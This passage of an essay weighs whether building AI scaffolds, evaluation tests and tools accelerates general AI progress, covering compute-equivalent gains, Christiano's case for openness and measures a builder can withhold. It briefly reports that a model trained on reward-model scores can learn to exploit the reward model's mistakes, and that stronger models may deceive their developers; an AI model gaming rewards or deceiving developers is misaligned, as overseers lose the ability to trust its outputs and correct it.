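Their evidence for safety was weaker than their evidence for performance. They used the reward model to choose between finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained on such scores can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes a similar criticism and proposes checking steps with ordinary programs where possible. Step labels from people are also expensive, and DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without any. *Inducing Process Supervision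 from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to check steps by rewarding it only for judging the outcome correctly. Ought feared that training on outcomes would prevail, and this has largely happened for reasoning models.

### Measuring the value of a better method

People who worry about this kind of side effect argue that getting more out of an existing model is itself a form of AI progress. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, offer a way to estimate how much. Suppose a model trained with an amount of computing power $C$ reaches a certain score with the help of a new method, and that without the method it would have taken $C'$ to reach the same score. The method's compute-equivalent gain is

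$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

A gain of 2 means that the method is worth as much as doubling the training compute, at least on that test.

Process supervision gives a worked example. With outcome supervision, OpenAI's smaller model solved about 52% of the problems, and a model pretrained with roughly 200 times as much compute solved 72%. Process supervision added about 8 points. If each multiplication of compute by the same factor adds the same number of points, then 200-fold compute is worth 20 points, and 8 points correspond to

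$$200^{8/20} \approx 8$$

The estimate is sensitive to small errors. An improvement of 6 points would have given a gain of about 5, and an improvement of 10 points would have given a gain of 14. The estimate also leaves out human labour, which comes to about 1,100 hours for 800,000 labels at five seconds each.

Most of the methods that Davidson and colleagues examined had gains above 5, and the fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the compute used to train the original model. This supports the worried view in one respect, since a small team that cannot afford to train a leading model can make one noticeably more capable.

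But a gain on one test may not carry over to other tasks. Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, had a gain of more than 20 on some factual and mathematical tests but did not improve significantly at translation, even though it could call a translator. Davidson and colleagues caution that extra training compute tends to help with many more tasks than a single method does. A gain of 8 from a scaffold for reading clinical trials would therefore matter much less to AI in general than eight times the training compute.

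### Christiano's case for openness

Paul Christiano argued in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) that publishing what AI agents can and can't do makes powerful AI less dangerous, even if it also attracts investment. He was then supporting ARC Evals, a team that tested models for dangerous abilities and was deciding how much to publish.

Part of the argument is that if a scaffold divides an agent's task into steps that people understand, they can see what the agent is doing and intervene. Better scaffolds also let people get the same usefulness from weaker models, which Christiano thought were less likely to deceive their developers.

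Another part concerns timing. In 2023 companies were spending billions on larger models but far less on agents. Christiano expected that the easy improvements to agents would come quickly once investment rose, so finding some of them early would leave fewer to arrive in a rush later. Suppose that speeding up agents takes away one day of preparation now and gives back $g$ days later, and that a later day is worth $v$ times as much because people will understand the danger better. The net effect, in present days, is

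$$gv - 1$$

Christiano guessed that $g$ was 0.5 and $v$ was about 2, which gives zero. But he was open to any value of $g$ from 0 to 0.9, so with the same $v$ the result ranges from a loss of 1 day to a gain of 0.8 days. He therefore described the effect of speeding up agents as roughly neutral, and advised against doing it deliberately for the sake of safety.

Both parts of the argument look weaker in 2026. Christiano thought that $g$ would be lower for areas that already attract heavy investment, and agents are now one of them. Developers also increasingly train models with RL inside their scaffolds. In the comments on *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Habryka predicted more training of this kind and less reliance on steps that people can follow. A reply that appears to be Christiano's even recommends improving performance with chain-of-thought and task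 decomposition and then distilling the result back into the model, although with rewards for the process. Under that plan, gains from scaffolds would also be used to improve the model's weights.

The case for sharing test results is stronger and does not depend on agents being safe. Governments and the public know less about AI's abilities than developers do, so accurate information should help them more. Christiano's "wild guess" was that the benefits were five to ten times the harms. A builder can often share such information without the method behind it. ARC Evals described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude but left out the transcripts and the details of its agents, though Christiano hoped it would eventually publish more.

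### Whether someone else would do it anyway

Christiano also doubted that individual discoveries make much difference to the pace of progress. For example, OpenAI's staff had discussed chain-of-thought prompting before they trained GPT-3, and GPT-3's users later found it for themselves. The same reasoning suggests that if one builder discovers that models should quote a paper before making claims about it, others will probably discover it too.

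The pace of progress also limits how long any one improvement matters. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that between 2023 and 2025, the training compute needed to match an existing level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. If the factor is $r$, other improvements match an eightfold gain after

$$t = \frac{\ln 8}{\ln r}$$

years, which is about nine months for $r = 16$ and six months for $r = 60$. At the older estimate of threefold progress a year, which covers only pretraining, it would take almost two years. These figures treat the gain as fully general, so they overstate the effect of a narrow tool. They also describe how quickly developers catch up with existing models, which may differ from progress at the frontier.

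Whether someone else would have done the work anyway has to be established case by case, and builders can easily use the claim as an excuse. Another commenter on Christiano's essay made this the main question for deciding what to build, and warned that several companies might each develop something dangerous because they expect the others to. The argument that someone else would do it is convincing for a prompting trick that many people are likely to try, but less so for a method that needs rare expertise or a long series of experiments.

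A small tool often produces enough data to matter in fine-tuning, though usually not in pretraining, where a few thousand conversations are a tiny share of trillions of tokens. OpenAI trained WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could use a web browser, on 6,209 demonstrations of people answering questions. According to Davidson and colleagues, increasing the number of demonstrations eightfold improved the model more than going from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters, a compute-equivalent gain of about 13 on that task. The 1,000 reasoning traces in *s1* had a similarly disproportionate effect. A small tool for specialists may also collect corrections that few other companies have.

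### What a builder can withhold

It is especially hard to build tools for AI safety research that don't also speed up general AI, since a tool that helps one kind of AI researcher is likely to help others. In 2023 some safety researchers proposed "cyborgism", in which a person steers a base model closely and uses it as an aid to thinking. The person supplies the goals, so the model does not need to act as an agent. The proposal's supporters worried that someone would record how people steered the model and train another model to do the steering. They suggested avoiding public demonstrations and ready-to-use tools, restricting access if that was not enough, and abandoning a line of work if the risk became too great.

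Forethought is more optimistic, expecting negotiation tools and other applications far from AI research to have very little effect on the general pace of AI. Where automating one kind of research could help automate another, it recommends weighing the benefit of having the tool early against the value of the delay from not building it.

A builder who decides to go ahead can still withhold several things, and each protects against a different route into the weights.

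| What the builder does | What it prevents | What it costs | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps few logs and deletes them early | Later training on stored traces, including by a buyer of the company | Faults are harder to find and fix | The company hosting the model still receives every request |
| Signs a contract that bars training | Training on traces by the company hosting the model | Legal work, and perhaps a more expensive plan | Storage for abuse checks, a breach, or weaker terms at renewal |
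| Runs an open-weight model on its own computers | A model company seeing either the traces or the prompts | Hardware, maintenance and often a weaker model | Users can still post their conversations |
| Keeps prompts and scaffold unpublished | Direct copying of the method | Other builders can't check or reuse it | A host can see the prompts, and others can rediscover the method |
| Keeps its task tests unpublished | Developers training or tuning models on the tests | Outsiders can't compare tools fairly | Other people can write similar tests |

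Running the model locally offers the most protection, but it is not an option for tasks that only the newest commercial models can manage. Asai and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model shows that a small local model can do useful literature work. The protection ends if the builder fine-tunes a local model on its users' corrections and then releases the weights or the dataset, because every model developer can then use them.

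A tool can use feedback from its users without training a model on it. According to the OECD, users of Elicit's literature search select relevant papers, and the tool then finds the papers those cite and later papers that cite them. The selections improve that user's results immediately, so a builder can delete them after the search without losing the main benefit.

Tests need more caution than they usually get, because developers can turn them into training environments. Suppose the charity writes 500 questions about follow-up periods in clinical trials, with answers and a program that marks responses. A developer could use all of this for RL without seeing any user's traces. Forethought recommends publishing such tests because developers can use them to speed up progress on the task they measure. It adds that the best tests for differential development are those where training improves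 other abilities as little as possible. The charity could therefore publish 50 narrow questions and the tool's scores on all 500, which would show users how reliable the tool is while keeping most of the questions and answers out of training. If the charity runs the other 450 on a hosted model, the host will see the questions but not the answers, so the charity still needs a contract that bars training on the questions.

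Deleting logs promptly and barring training by contract are probably the best first steps for a small builder, because they take little effort and don't make the tool less helpful to its users. Keeping a method secret is less certain to help, because others may soon discover the method, and secrecy deprives people doing similar work of something useful. Ought wanted other developers to copy its way of supervising AI, so secrecy would have defeated much of its purpose.
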